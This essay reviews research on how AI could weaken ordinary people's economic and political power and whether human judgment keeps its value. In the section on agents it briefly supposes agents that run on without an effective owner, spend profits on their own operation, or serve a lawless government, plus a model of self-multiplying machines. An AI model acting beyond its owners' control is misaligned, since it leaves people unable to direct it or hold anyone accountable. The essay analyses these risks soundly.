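If only a few jobs stay reserved for people, everyone else will need another source of income, and the obvious one is owning AI. Suppose ten accountants own equal shares of their firm when AI agents take over the books. Their dividends could easily exceed their old wages, but they would lose the leverage that came from being able to strike. When they did the work themselves, the firm would have lost its clients if they had walked out in the week before the tax deadline. With agents doing the work, their absence would not affect the firm. They would still have votes at shareholders' meetings, a different kind of power that a person living on a government benefit lacks.

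*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways people keep companies and governments working in their interest. The explicit way is deliberate action, such as voting, striking and boycotting. The implicit way is through dependence, because a company or government that can't function without people has to keep them healthy, educated and fairly cooperative, whatever its leaders would prefer. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

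Losing it wouldn't necessarily make people poor. In Restrepo's ten-worker example, nobody's pay falls, even as the workers' share of output shrinks to 1%. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of change relative disempowerment. People may live better than before, but the economy responds less and less to what they want. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI outcompetes them for land and energy.

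### Why governments and companies look after people

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten their rulers' hold on power by voting or rebelling. AI that can do people's jobs removes the financial reason and, Drago and Laine think, weakens the political one.

The process would start in large firms, which would stop hiring juniors and then lay off more senior staff as AI improved. Households would earn less, and governments would collect less tax from wages and more from AI companies. Schools would no longer pay for themselves by producing better-paid taxpayers, so governments would have less reason to fund them. People who objected would be unable to strike because they would have no jobs, and the police and army would depend less on human recruits.

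Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with diverse economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has over $24 trillion in untapped minerals, but nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. War and bad government are also to blame. Still, a government that gets its money from oil or minerals needs a road to the port more than good schools. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because it won't run out and can replace officials and soldiers.

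They also give a much older example of how technology can change whom rulers need. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Ironworking later made it possible to arm large armies, and power and wealth became less concentrated.

### Testing the argument

Losing work doesn't always mean losing income, since pensioners and shareholders live without wages. But this helps only people who have a pension or own enough to live on.

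The shift in tax revenue is the easiest part of the argument to check. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, a group made up mostly of rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse will be taking hold when other governments depend on corporate taxes about as much as these two depend on oil.

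Pensioners are also a counterexample to the claim that governments neglect people whose work they don't need. Rich countries spend heavily on pensions and health care for the old. Old people's votes explain this spending better than investment in future taxpayers does. But pensioners have allies, because their children pay taxes and most workers expect to retire. If nearly everyone lived like a pensioner, the main taxpayers would be the owners of AI, who would never need a state pension.

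Oman and Equatorial Guinea show that similar oil wealth can lead to very different treatment of the population. Each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s on. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's finding that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Fear of losing power can therefore protect people whose work a ruler doesn't need. Drago and Laine doubt this protection would last, because AI surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolts easy to suppress.

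Norway used its oil wealth to build a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. It was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil. Another study that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, army and oil platforms, and about 70% of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil. No country has yet been able to do without its people, so there has been no full test of whether owning a source of wealth can replace being needed.

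The right to vote doesn't depend on having a job, so votes can protect people without work. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue but matter less, because politicians might rely on AI to recommend laws, write them and explain what they mean. Votes also protect people only if somebody will enforce the result. Soldiers and officials can refuse to serve a government that ignores the law, but AI systems might serve it anyway.

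Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes each loss of human influence leading to further losses but leaves out organised opposition. People act on what they expect, which is why depositors' fear of a bank failure can ruin a sound bank. Workers' fear of losing their jobs could likewise cause major conflict before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Opposition would have the best chance early on, while employers still need workers and strikes can be effective.

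### Inherited capital

Even if people keep their votes and the law protects everyone's property, ownership could become extremely concentrated. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow across generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. When there were more hammers than workers to use them, an extra hammer earned less and each worker earned more, so workers shared in the gains. This limit on inequality ends once machines can operate without workers.

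Differences in savings rates and returns compound quickly. Suppose a rich family starts with $1 million, earns 10% a year and saves 80% of that income, while a poorer family starts with $100,000, earns 7% and saves half. After 50 years, the rich family has about $47 million and the poorer one about $560,000, so the gap has grown from 10 times to 84 times the poorer family's wealth.

Wealth is already very unequal. The US Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. The poorer half of the population has about half its wealth in property, mostly ordinary homes, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little from automation. Many new AI companies are private and open only to large investors.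 In the past, successful founders displaced some old fortunes, but this would stop if AI replaced founders too.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep worldwide tax on large amounts of capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Such a tax would be easier to justify than today's taxes, because governments would no longer need to encourage hard work by letting people keep most of what they earn. But it would also be easier to avoid. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital, and investors start putting all their new money into the one with lower taxes. That country would have twice as much capital as the other after around a decade if capital earns 5% a year, but within a year if it earns 100%.

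Economists can accept the forecast for wages and still reject the tax. Albrecht therefore treats the two claims separately, and complains that the debate mixes several issues, including who actually pays taxes. In Restrepo's example, the owners of compute would pay. Each unit of compute adds $50,000 to output with or without a tax, so a 20% tax on compute would leave a worker's pay at $50,000 and cut the owner's income from each unit to $40,000. Owners might then build less compute, or build it abroad.

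Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic arguments about AI's future often rely on unstated assumptions. Trammell and Patel state several of theirs. They say inequality would keep growing only if the shocks that have broken up fortunes in the past, such as large wars and spendthrift heirs, became rare. They also accept that AI could help small savers pool their money, which might bring small savers' returns closer to those of large investors, but they doubt that the gap would disappear.

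They are more hopeful than Drago and Laine about democracy. They think power can come from the ability to cause destruction as well as from being necessary for production, and that a society could try to keep such power widely shared. They compare this to exercise, which people used to get through physical work and now have to get at the gym. But they don't say what the political equivalent of a gym would be, and it is hard to spread the ability to cause destruction without spreading the danger.

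### When agents buy, hire and sign contracts

Owning AI gives people control over the economy only if they decide what the AI does. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers agents given instructions as general as "go make $1 million". The owner sets the goal, but the agent has to choose the products, prices and suppliers, and perhaps other agents to hire.

An agent that shops for its owner can compare far more offers than a person can, which should push prices down. But people can't describe all their preferences in advance, so the agent will sometimes buy the wrong thing. Across a million agents, unrelated mistakes mostly cancel out, but if the agents share a bias, such as toward one online marketplace, prices will partly reflect that bias instead of what people want. Hadfield and Koh also cite a model of matching, as in dating, in which an AI "clone" searches for a partner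 on a person's behalf. In that model, when enough different qualities matter, a person does better by meeting two people face to face than by having a slightly inaccurate clone search through an unlimited number of other clones.

Agents could also make firms much larger. People communicate slowly and need supervision, which limits how much one firm can manage. Agents can share information almost instantly, and developers can try to design them not to shirk. In one model that Hadfield and Koh describe, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries. Fewer boards would then make more of the economy's decisions, even if millions of people owned the shares.

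People can't follow agents that trade with each other thousands of times a minute. Automated trading probably worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. To limit the damage a crash in agent markets would do to the rest of the economy, Tomašev and colleagues suggest partly separating the two, perhaps by giving agents their own currency. They also propose having AI monitors watch every transaction, other automated systems freeze suspicious ones and collect evidence, and people decide only the hardest or most important cases. If agents make 10,000 deals a day and 0.1% of them reach a person, that person can manage the ten reviews, but their control over the other 9,990 deals depends entirely on the rules the monitors follow.

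### Owners who direct and owners who approve

Two people can own similar agents and have very different amounts of control over them.

| | Owner directs the agent | Owner only approves its choices | Agent has no effective owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A shopkeeper sets the range, the budget and the limits on prices | A managing partner signs whatever the AI recommends | A trading agent keeps running after its owner loses the keys |
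| Who decides what the business does | The owner | Mostly the agent | The agent, guided by its old instructions |
| Who gets the profit | The owner | The owner | Nobody, while the agent spends it on its own operation |
| Who pays for harm | The owner | The owner, who may not have understood the decision | Possibly nobody |

To direct their agents, owners must know enough to disagree with them and be able to bear the consequences. Hadfield and Koh describe a model of who should decide last when several decision-makers check the same work. Each one's score is the chance of correcting an existing error divided by the chance of introducing a new one, and whoever has the highest score should go last. Suppose a person corrects 50% of errors and introduces a new one 5% of the time, which gives a score of 10. An AI that corrects 60% but introduces new errors 10% of the time scores 6, so the person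 should decide last. If a better AI corrects the same 60% but introduces new errors only 3% of the time, it scores 20 and should decide last. An owner who still insists on the last word then has to accept worse decisions, while competitors may let the AI decide last.

Some people want AI agents that no one owns. *The Agent Economy* proposes agents that own assets and make binding agreements as "genuine economic peers to humans". Qu and colleagues suggest that a developer might release a self-funding agent as an open-ended experiment, much as Bitcoin began, and that the agent could keep running after the developer lost interest.

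Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to assign legal responsibility for what AI agents do. The law could require every agent to have a registered person or company that is responsible for all its actions. But courts rarely hold people liable for harm they couldn't have foreseen or prevented, and an agent with very general instructions may cause a lot of such harm. Alternatively, the law could treat agents as legal persons, as it does companies, and require them to hold assets that a court could seize. That would help victims get compensation. But unlike a company, whose profits ultimately go to its shareholders, an agent without an owner could build up wealth that benefits nobody.

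Hadfield and Koh cite an extreme case, a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some machines, called "mutants", multiply faster than the rest, and buyers can't reliably tell them apart. The mutants displace the other machines, all production goes into making more machines, and human consumption falls to zero. This is a theoretical result, not a forecast, but it shows how an economy can stay very productive without serving people.

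### What each way of sharing the gains restores

Suppose AI produces $10 million a year in a community of 100 people, and ten of them own all of it. The other 90 need $50,000 each, or $4.5 million. The community could provide this income in three ways that would give the 90 different amounts of power: tax the owners and pay out cash, set up a public fund that owns 45% of the AI, or give each of the 90 people 0.5% of the shares.

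| Measure | Power it gives people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | Income and spending power, but no ownership or control | A later government can cut them |
| Tax on capital or compute | None directly, though it weakens the largest owners | Owners can move their investments abroad |
| Public fund | Shared ownership, with control through elections | Whoever runs the government controls the fund |
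| Broad share ownership | Personal ownership and a vote in company decisions | People can sell their shares, and large owners can outvote them |

Cash helps people quickly and doesn't require them to manage investments. But it depends on the government continuing to collect the money, and Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxes AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind other countries. Owners can't move land and other natural resources, so taxes on these are harder to escape. But Trammell and Patel estimate that such resources earn at most about 5% of world income, which limits what the tax can raise. They also favour heavy taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones, since people seem to care less about money they leave to their heirs than about money they will spend themselves.

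A public fund protects people better than cash if voters control the government. If they don't, the fund worsens the problem Drago and Laine describe, because rulers own the AI and need the public even less. Trammell and Patel prefer to give people their own capital, since this spreads power as well as income.

Personal shares carry less power than they seem to. In the community of 100, the 90 new shareholders own 45% of the AI, so the ten original owners can outvote them on everything. Giving the 90 slightly more than half the shares would raise their income only to about $55,600 each, but they could choose the board if they voted together. Some would probably sell their shares, and their children would inherit nothing. Trammell and Patel suggest that preventing this might require limits on how fast people can spend their assets.

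Tomašev and colleagues instead propose sharing out access to AI. Each person's agent would receive the same amount of a special currency and use it to bid for computing power, data and other shared resources. This would give people some influence over what AI works on, though a better agent could still bid more skilfully with the same budget.

None of these measures makes employers need people again. Drago and Laine would also try to keep people needed, at first by favouring AI that helps people do more, and later by giving everyone AI that acts on their behalf. Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to try to keep human work necessary forever. If they are right, a company's small shareholders could still vote out its board, but they would have no bargaining power from threatening to stop working.

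## Whether creativity and vision keep people relevant

Trammell and Patel would be wrong if some kind of human work kept gaining value as AI improved. The usual candidate is creativity or vision. The claim is that as carrying out tasks becomes cheap, deciding what is worth doing becomes more valuable, and people will make that decision. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compares this to the change from rowing boats to ships with engines. People used to both row and steer. Engines took over the rowing, and working out where the ship should go became a set of specialised jobs.

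A ship's bridge needs far fewer people than a bank of oars, so the comparison doesn't show how many people would still have work. The claim holds widely only if better AI makes judgment more valuable, people are better at judgment than AI, enough people are good at it, and someone pays them for it.

### What "vision" can mean

Suppose an accounting firm wants new business. Someone has to produce ideas, such as a fixed-price service for restaurants, and someone has to choose among them by predicting which ones clients will buy. Someone may first have had to notice an opportunity, perhaps because restaurant owners kept calling with the same question about tips. Someone also has to decide what the firm is for, such as growth or shorter working weeks for the partners.

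Producing ideas, choosing among them and noticing opportunities are abilities, so researchers can test whether people or AI systems are better at them. Setting goals is a matter of authority. A partner in a firm has the right to set its goals even with no imagination and poor taste, and an AI system doesn't gain that right by having excellent taste. Arguments about human vision often confuse the two. Dull advertising written by AI is evidence about its ability, but people still choose what AI works on, even at the companies that delegate the most, and that is mainly evidence about authority.

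### A bicycle for the mind

Steve Jobs called the computer a bicycle for the mind. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models someone who improves a piece of work step by step, such as a designer refining a product. In each round, the designer sees a further improvement with probability g. Making each improvement is worth M after subtracting the effort. The work ends when the designer sees nothing more to improve.

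After each improvement, the designer is back in the same position as at the start. The expected total value V is therefore

V = g(M + V), which gives V = gM/(1 − g).

On average, a designer with a g of 0.5 makes one improvement and one with a g of 0.9 makes nine. A tool such as design software raises M by making each improvement easier or better.

| | Each improvement is worth 1 | Each improvement is worth 3 |
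|---|---|---|
| Total value, g = 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Total value, g = 0.9 | 9 | 27 |
| Difference | 8 | 24 |
| Ratio | 9 | 9 |

The tool triples the difference in output between the two designers, so an employer would now pay up to 24 more for the better one instead of 8. Judgment has therefore become more valuable in money, but not relative to the other designer's output, because the better designer still produces nine times as much.

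Agrawal and colleagues call g "opportunity judgment", the ability to see what is worth starting or improving. They distinguish it from "payoff judgment", the ability to know which action is best once the situation is clear. In their example, a doctor has to work out which of two diseases a patient has and then choose a treatment. Suppose the right treatment is worth $10,000 to the patient, the wrong one does $5,000 of harm, and AI raises the accuracy of the diagnosis from 70% to 90%. A doctor who knows how to treat 90% of the conditions they diagnose then creates an extra $2,700 of value per patient. A doctor who knows how to treat only 20% of them adds $600, because a more accurate diagnosis helps only when the doctor knows which treatment to choose.

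A better tool doesn't always make payoff judgment more valuable. If doctors relied on the AI so much that they stopped looking carefully, accuracy could fall, and knowing the right treatment would then be worth less.

Tools also replace some of the skill people need to carry out an improvement, which helps unskilled people most. Agrawal and colleagues show that inequality can therefore fall at first and rise later. In the invented example below, one designer draws well and has a g of 0.5. The other draws badly but sees more to improve, with a g of 0.6.

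| | No tool | Basic tool | Advanced tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value per improvement, good at drawing | $1,000 | $1,200 | $2,000 |
| Value per improvement, bad at drawing | $400 | $800 | $2,000 |
| Total, good at drawing | $1,000 | $1,200 | $2,000 |
| Total, bad at drawing | $600 | $1,200 | $3,000 |

The basic tool closes the gap between the two designers, but the advanced tool reopens it in the other direction, because drawing no longer matters and only judgment separates them. This pattern requires people's skill to vary a lot relative to their opportunity judgment. If they differed only in judgment, better tools would increase inequality from the start. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the studies in which AI helped weaker workers most, such as the one on customer support staff, may describe only the early stage.

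### Why better tools could discourage automation

Agrawal and colleagues also use the model to argue that better tools can make full automation less likely. They assume an automated system works with judgment its designers fixed in advance, so it identifies only some of the opportunities a person would. Even a small shortfall matters, because the work ends the first time the system fails to find an improvement.

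Suppose a person has a g of 0.9 and the system has a g of 0.81, which is 10% lower. The person makes nine improvements on average and the system makes about 4.3. If the person's improvements are worth 1 each, the system's would have to be worth 2.1 each to match the person's total. If a better tool raises the value of the person's improvements to 3 each, the system's would have to be worth 6.3 each. Agrawal and colleagues think this helps explain why full automation often takes so long. AT&T, for example, took nearly a century to fully automate telephone switching.

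But in this argument, only the person gets the better tool. If the automated system benefits equally, both totals triple, the person's lead stays at 2.1 to 1, and the firm still saves a salary by automating. The model also rules out the system having better judgment than the person. With a g of 0.95, the system would make 19 improvements on average, more than twice as many as the person.

Today's agents don't fit the assumption of fixed judgment very well either. A coding agent can abandon one design for another halfway through a task, and Agrawal and colleagues themselves write that generative AI provides aspects of both kinds of judgment. The model is a good account of why human judgment is valuable while AI's is worse, but we can't use it to predict how long AI's judgment will stay worse.

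### When trying everything is cheaper than choosing

Some evidence suggests that cognitive tools reward judgment. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study of scientists who gained access to Microsoft's Kinect, a machine vision device made for a games console. Specialists in machine vision published less afterwards, while generalists who could see new uses for the device benefited more. In another study, a researcher gave ChatGPT to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. It helped weaker debaters make their arguments clearer and helped stronger debaters improve their credibility, rhetoric and refutations. Agrawal and colleagues interpret clarity as execution and the other qualities as closer to judgment.

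Cheap execution can also make the ability to judge which ideas will succeed nearly worthless. Suppose a firm has 100 product ideas, ten of which would succeed and earn $50,000 each. A person with perfect judgment knows which ten, but if the firm can cheaply try all 100, that knowledge saves it only the small cost of trying the other 90.

| | A test costs $10,000 | A test costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
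| Profit from testing all 100 ideas | −$500,000 | $490,000 |
| Profit from testing only the ten good ones | $400,000 | $499,000 |
| Value of perfect judgment | $400,000 | $9,000 |

When tests are expensive, a firm without this person is better off testing nothing, so the person's judgment is worth the whole $400,000. When tests are cheap, the firm can test every idea and find the ten good ones without that judgment. Cheap execution therefore makes choosing from a list of ideas less valuable, but noticing an opportunity that nobody has listed more valuable. Testing everything works only if tests are also quick and conclusive. A drug company can't run clinical trials on every molecule, and a firm that launched 90 bad products would annoy its customers.

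Mathematics in 2026 looks like the right-hand column. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. Finding all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the company's prices. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

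On October 6, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Within 24 hours, the company withdrew three of the papers because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

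People chose the 4,000 problems, so in a sense they were still directing the work. But giving a model thousands of problems and seeing which ones it solves takes much less judgment than picking one problem and spending five years on it, a choice that a young mathematician's career used to depend on heavily.

People contributed even less of the creative work to an algorithm that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted on November 23. It finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network, in time proportional to the size of the network and without random choices. Computer scientists had sought such an algorithm for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three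 used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying its work.

The AI was creative here in any ordinary sense of the word. People supplied the question, but choosing it required no unusual vision because specialists already knew it and agreed that it was important.

The solutions still leave mathematicians with work to do. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI, who call the release "the beginning, not the completion". People may still be better at posing new questions, which these results don't test. Narayanan argues that human understanding is part of the purpose of science, and predicts new jobs for people who work out what an AI's solution means. Those jobs would depend on universities or governments paying for understanding even when they could use the result without it.

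### How AI's ideas compare with people's

Narayanan calls creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task", unlike a proof, which a computer can check. He thinks AI is nowhere near the great "Eureka moments" of science, in which someone connects fields that seemed unrelated. People can also sleep on a problem and return with a better way of thinking about it, which he says today's AI systems can't do. He describes these explanations as hypotheses that researchers still need to test.

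*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the most careful experiment on this subject, tested research ideas about language models, some from human experts and some from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers in an earlier study had rated the AI's ideas higher. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea to carry out. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects, and each wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

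| Average score (1 to 10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell far more than scores for the human ones on every measure, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This shows that the AI's ideas looked better than they were. The human ideas ended up ahead, but with only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, that lead could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that people's ideas were better in the end. The model is also more than two years old now.

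A larger comparison, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, November 2026), gave six AI models access to the research literature up to the end of 2025 and asked them to propose new projects in four areas of computing. It then compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers that researchers in those areas published in 2026. On average, the AI proposals matched the human papers only 18% as closely as the human papers matched one another.

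The models came much closer to people in what they chose to study than in how they proposed to study it. For example, one human paper and one AI proposal both tried to reduce the delay when a computer loads parts of a large model into memory. The human researchers retrained the model to reuse parts that it had loaded recently. The AI proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which parts it would need next. These models were worse at finding an approach than at finding a problem, which fits poorly with the popular view that people will supply the direction and AI will work out the details.

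A proposal can differ from every published paper and still be good, so Zhong and colleagues also asked 11 reviewers to rate 192 documents without knowing their source. On a scale from 0 to 100 for expected success, the AI proposals scored 50 and the human papers 71. Proposals that matched no human paper scored lowest, at 47, so they were probably weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

This comparison favours people, because failed human projects rarely become papers, while the AI proposals included everything the models generated. Most of the models were also small or cheap, and none was among the strongest available. Even so, one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution. Matching human research is a poor measure of quality on its own, since the model that matched the most human ideas received the lowest ratings.

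AI's ideas also tend to resemble each other. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared the ideas in 11,683 published papers with ideas from nine AI models, which were given a few earlier studies that had probably inspired each paper. Between 47% and 64% of the AI ideas connected separate lines of existing work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. People more often found an unexplained result, a hidden risk or something that nobody had measured properly.

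Individual AI ideas could still be good. The AI system that Chen and colleagues used to score ideas rated those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 as slightly more specific than the human ones. But if every firm asks similar models for ideas, different ideas become scarce, and a person who has one may be worth a lot.

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) estimates the impact of AI's ideas from how often scientists cite similar papers. AI's ideas scored 21% lower than human papers that built on the same earlier work. The gap appeared in 11 of 12 fields, all except mathematics. However, the measure only weakly predicts how often scientists will cite any particular paper.

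### Who is better at choosing

People may be no better than AI at picking the best ideas from a list. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, experts' ratings of an idea before anyone had tried it were mostly poor predictors of its ratings afterwards.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked human experts and a language model to predict which of two methods from a published paper had performed better. Groups of five experts, deciding by majority vote, got 22 of 45 pairs right, about as many as they would have by guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on the results of earlier research got 29 right. Even counting only the best expert on each topic, people got 27 right.

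A difference of seven pairs is small, so luck may explain part of it, and ordinary AI models did no better than chance. But the trained model was also right 77% of the time on a larger set of 1,585 pairs. It probably learned something real about which ideas work, using records that any AI company can collect.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations in place of a checkable answer. They trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period to predict which paper in each pair had been cited more. Their best model was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which did not have that training. Citations partly reflect fashion, so a model trained this way might learn to prefer popular subjects. Still, the results weaken Narayanan's argument that AI will struggle because nobody can check good judgment, since AI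 can learn from even an imperfect check.

People still do much better than AI at some practical decisions. *EuroExec* (2026) tested six leading AI models on 413 complex questions about executive decisions in Europe. The best models answered about half of them acceptably, while human experts did so for more than 90%. AI systems also graded the answers poorly, because they missed important information that human graders noticed.

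Human judgment therefore seems better than AI for now when a decision depends on many details of a particular situation, though its lead is less clear when there are thousands of past outcomes to learn from. The lead may also shrink quickly, as METR found with AI-designed tests.

### How many people have good judgment, and who pays for it

Even if people stay ahead of AI, good judgment is unlikely to be both common and highly paid. If most people have enough of it, competition will keep pay low, as it does for crossing guards, and if only a few do, only those few will earn high pay.

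The bicycle model shows how few designers a firm might need. Suppose clients want 27 units of design work. Without the tool, the firm could employ 27 designers with a g of 0.5, or three with a g of 0.9. With it, the firm needs nine of the weaker designers or one of the stronger ones. The tool triples each designer's output, but unless clients buy more, the firm no longer needs two of the three stronger designers.

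*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about knowledge work. In its model, human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their lead over AI is greatest. Routine knowledge workers could eventually lose all their work if AI becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses. People who know too little may also fail to benefit from AI's advice. Agrawal and colleagues' paper on cognitive tools cites a study of small businesses in Kenya in which AI advice did not help the weakest businesses.

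Many young mathematicians don't expect to be among the lucky few. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and almost all of them answered before OpenAI's October release. Even if their fears turn out to be wrong, they will reduce the supply of human judgment if they drive talented students out of mathematics.

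Those who do have good ideas need a way to profit from them. The bicycle model assumes that people earn the value they create, but employers usually own the ideas their staff have at work. Independent inventors face a different problem, because agents that make an idea easier to carry out also make it easier to copy. Suppose a designer invents a service that earns $10,000 a month until rivals copy it. If copying takes a year, the designer earns $120,000. If rivals' agents can do it in a month, the designer earns $10,000. Slow execution used to protect such ideas, and patents, secrecy or loyal customers can still protect some of them.

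It can even be unclear whose idea a discovery was. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, which scientists use to edit genes. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of copying the work deliberately, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

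The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does. If Mestre is right, the discovery required human judgment about where to look, which would support the claim about human vision. But the AI got most of the public credit, so the people who supplied the judgment might still have gained little from it.

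### If AI's judgment equals ours

People who think humans will stay relevant usually give one of three reasons: human vision is better, customers prefer human work, or people have the right to set goals. These reasons often lead to the same prediction today, but their predictions would differ if AI's judgment became as good as ours.

| Reason | If AI's judgment equals ours | Who earns an income from it |
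|---|---|---|
| Human vision is better | No longer true | A few people with rare judgment, until AI catches up |
| Customers prefer human work | Can still be true | Possibly many in care and teaching, but few in music and art |
| People have the right to set goals | Still true | Nobody for setting goals as such, though owners profit from their property |

If human vision were no longer better, it would earn no more than the compute that could replace it, as in Restrepo's model.

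A preference for human work, one of Susskind's limits on automation, doesn't depend on ability. Music provides some evidence of how strong this preference is. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the streaming service Deezer reports that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on its busiest days. These tracks make up only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. If the fraud rate were still 85%, genuine streams of AI tracks would make up less than half a percent of all streams.

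These figures are weaker evidence of listeners' preferences than they seem, because Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, so many listeners never come across them. Others may avoid them because the songs are bad, not because a machine made them. A test would have to offer people equally good songs, tell only some listeners which songs were AI-made, and compare what the two groups played. Even a strong preference for human musicians might enrich only a few stars. A preference for human nurses or teachers would create work for far more people, because each can look after only so many patients or pupils.

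The right to set goals is the most secure of the three. An AI system might know better than the accounting partners which clients would make them happy, but it would still be working out how to achieve what they want. If it overruled them about what they should want, it would be making a decision that doesn't depend on skill. Some of Narayanan's arguments concern this right. He opposes automating peer review, in which scientists judge each other's papers, because it would give AI control over the direction of research. That objection would apply even if AI wrote better reviews.

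Peer review also shows how little income such a right can provide, since journals rarely pay reviewers. Voters aren't paid for choosing a government either. In a company, the right to set goals belongs to the owners, who can direct a thousand agents with a single instruction and don't need employees to tell them what they want. Customers influence production through what they buy, but only if they have money.

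A government could pay people to help set public goals, much as many courts pay jurors. It could pay thousands of randomly chosen citizens well to decide what publicly owned AI should work on. This would give them an income and some influence, but only as long as voters or rulers were willing to fund it.
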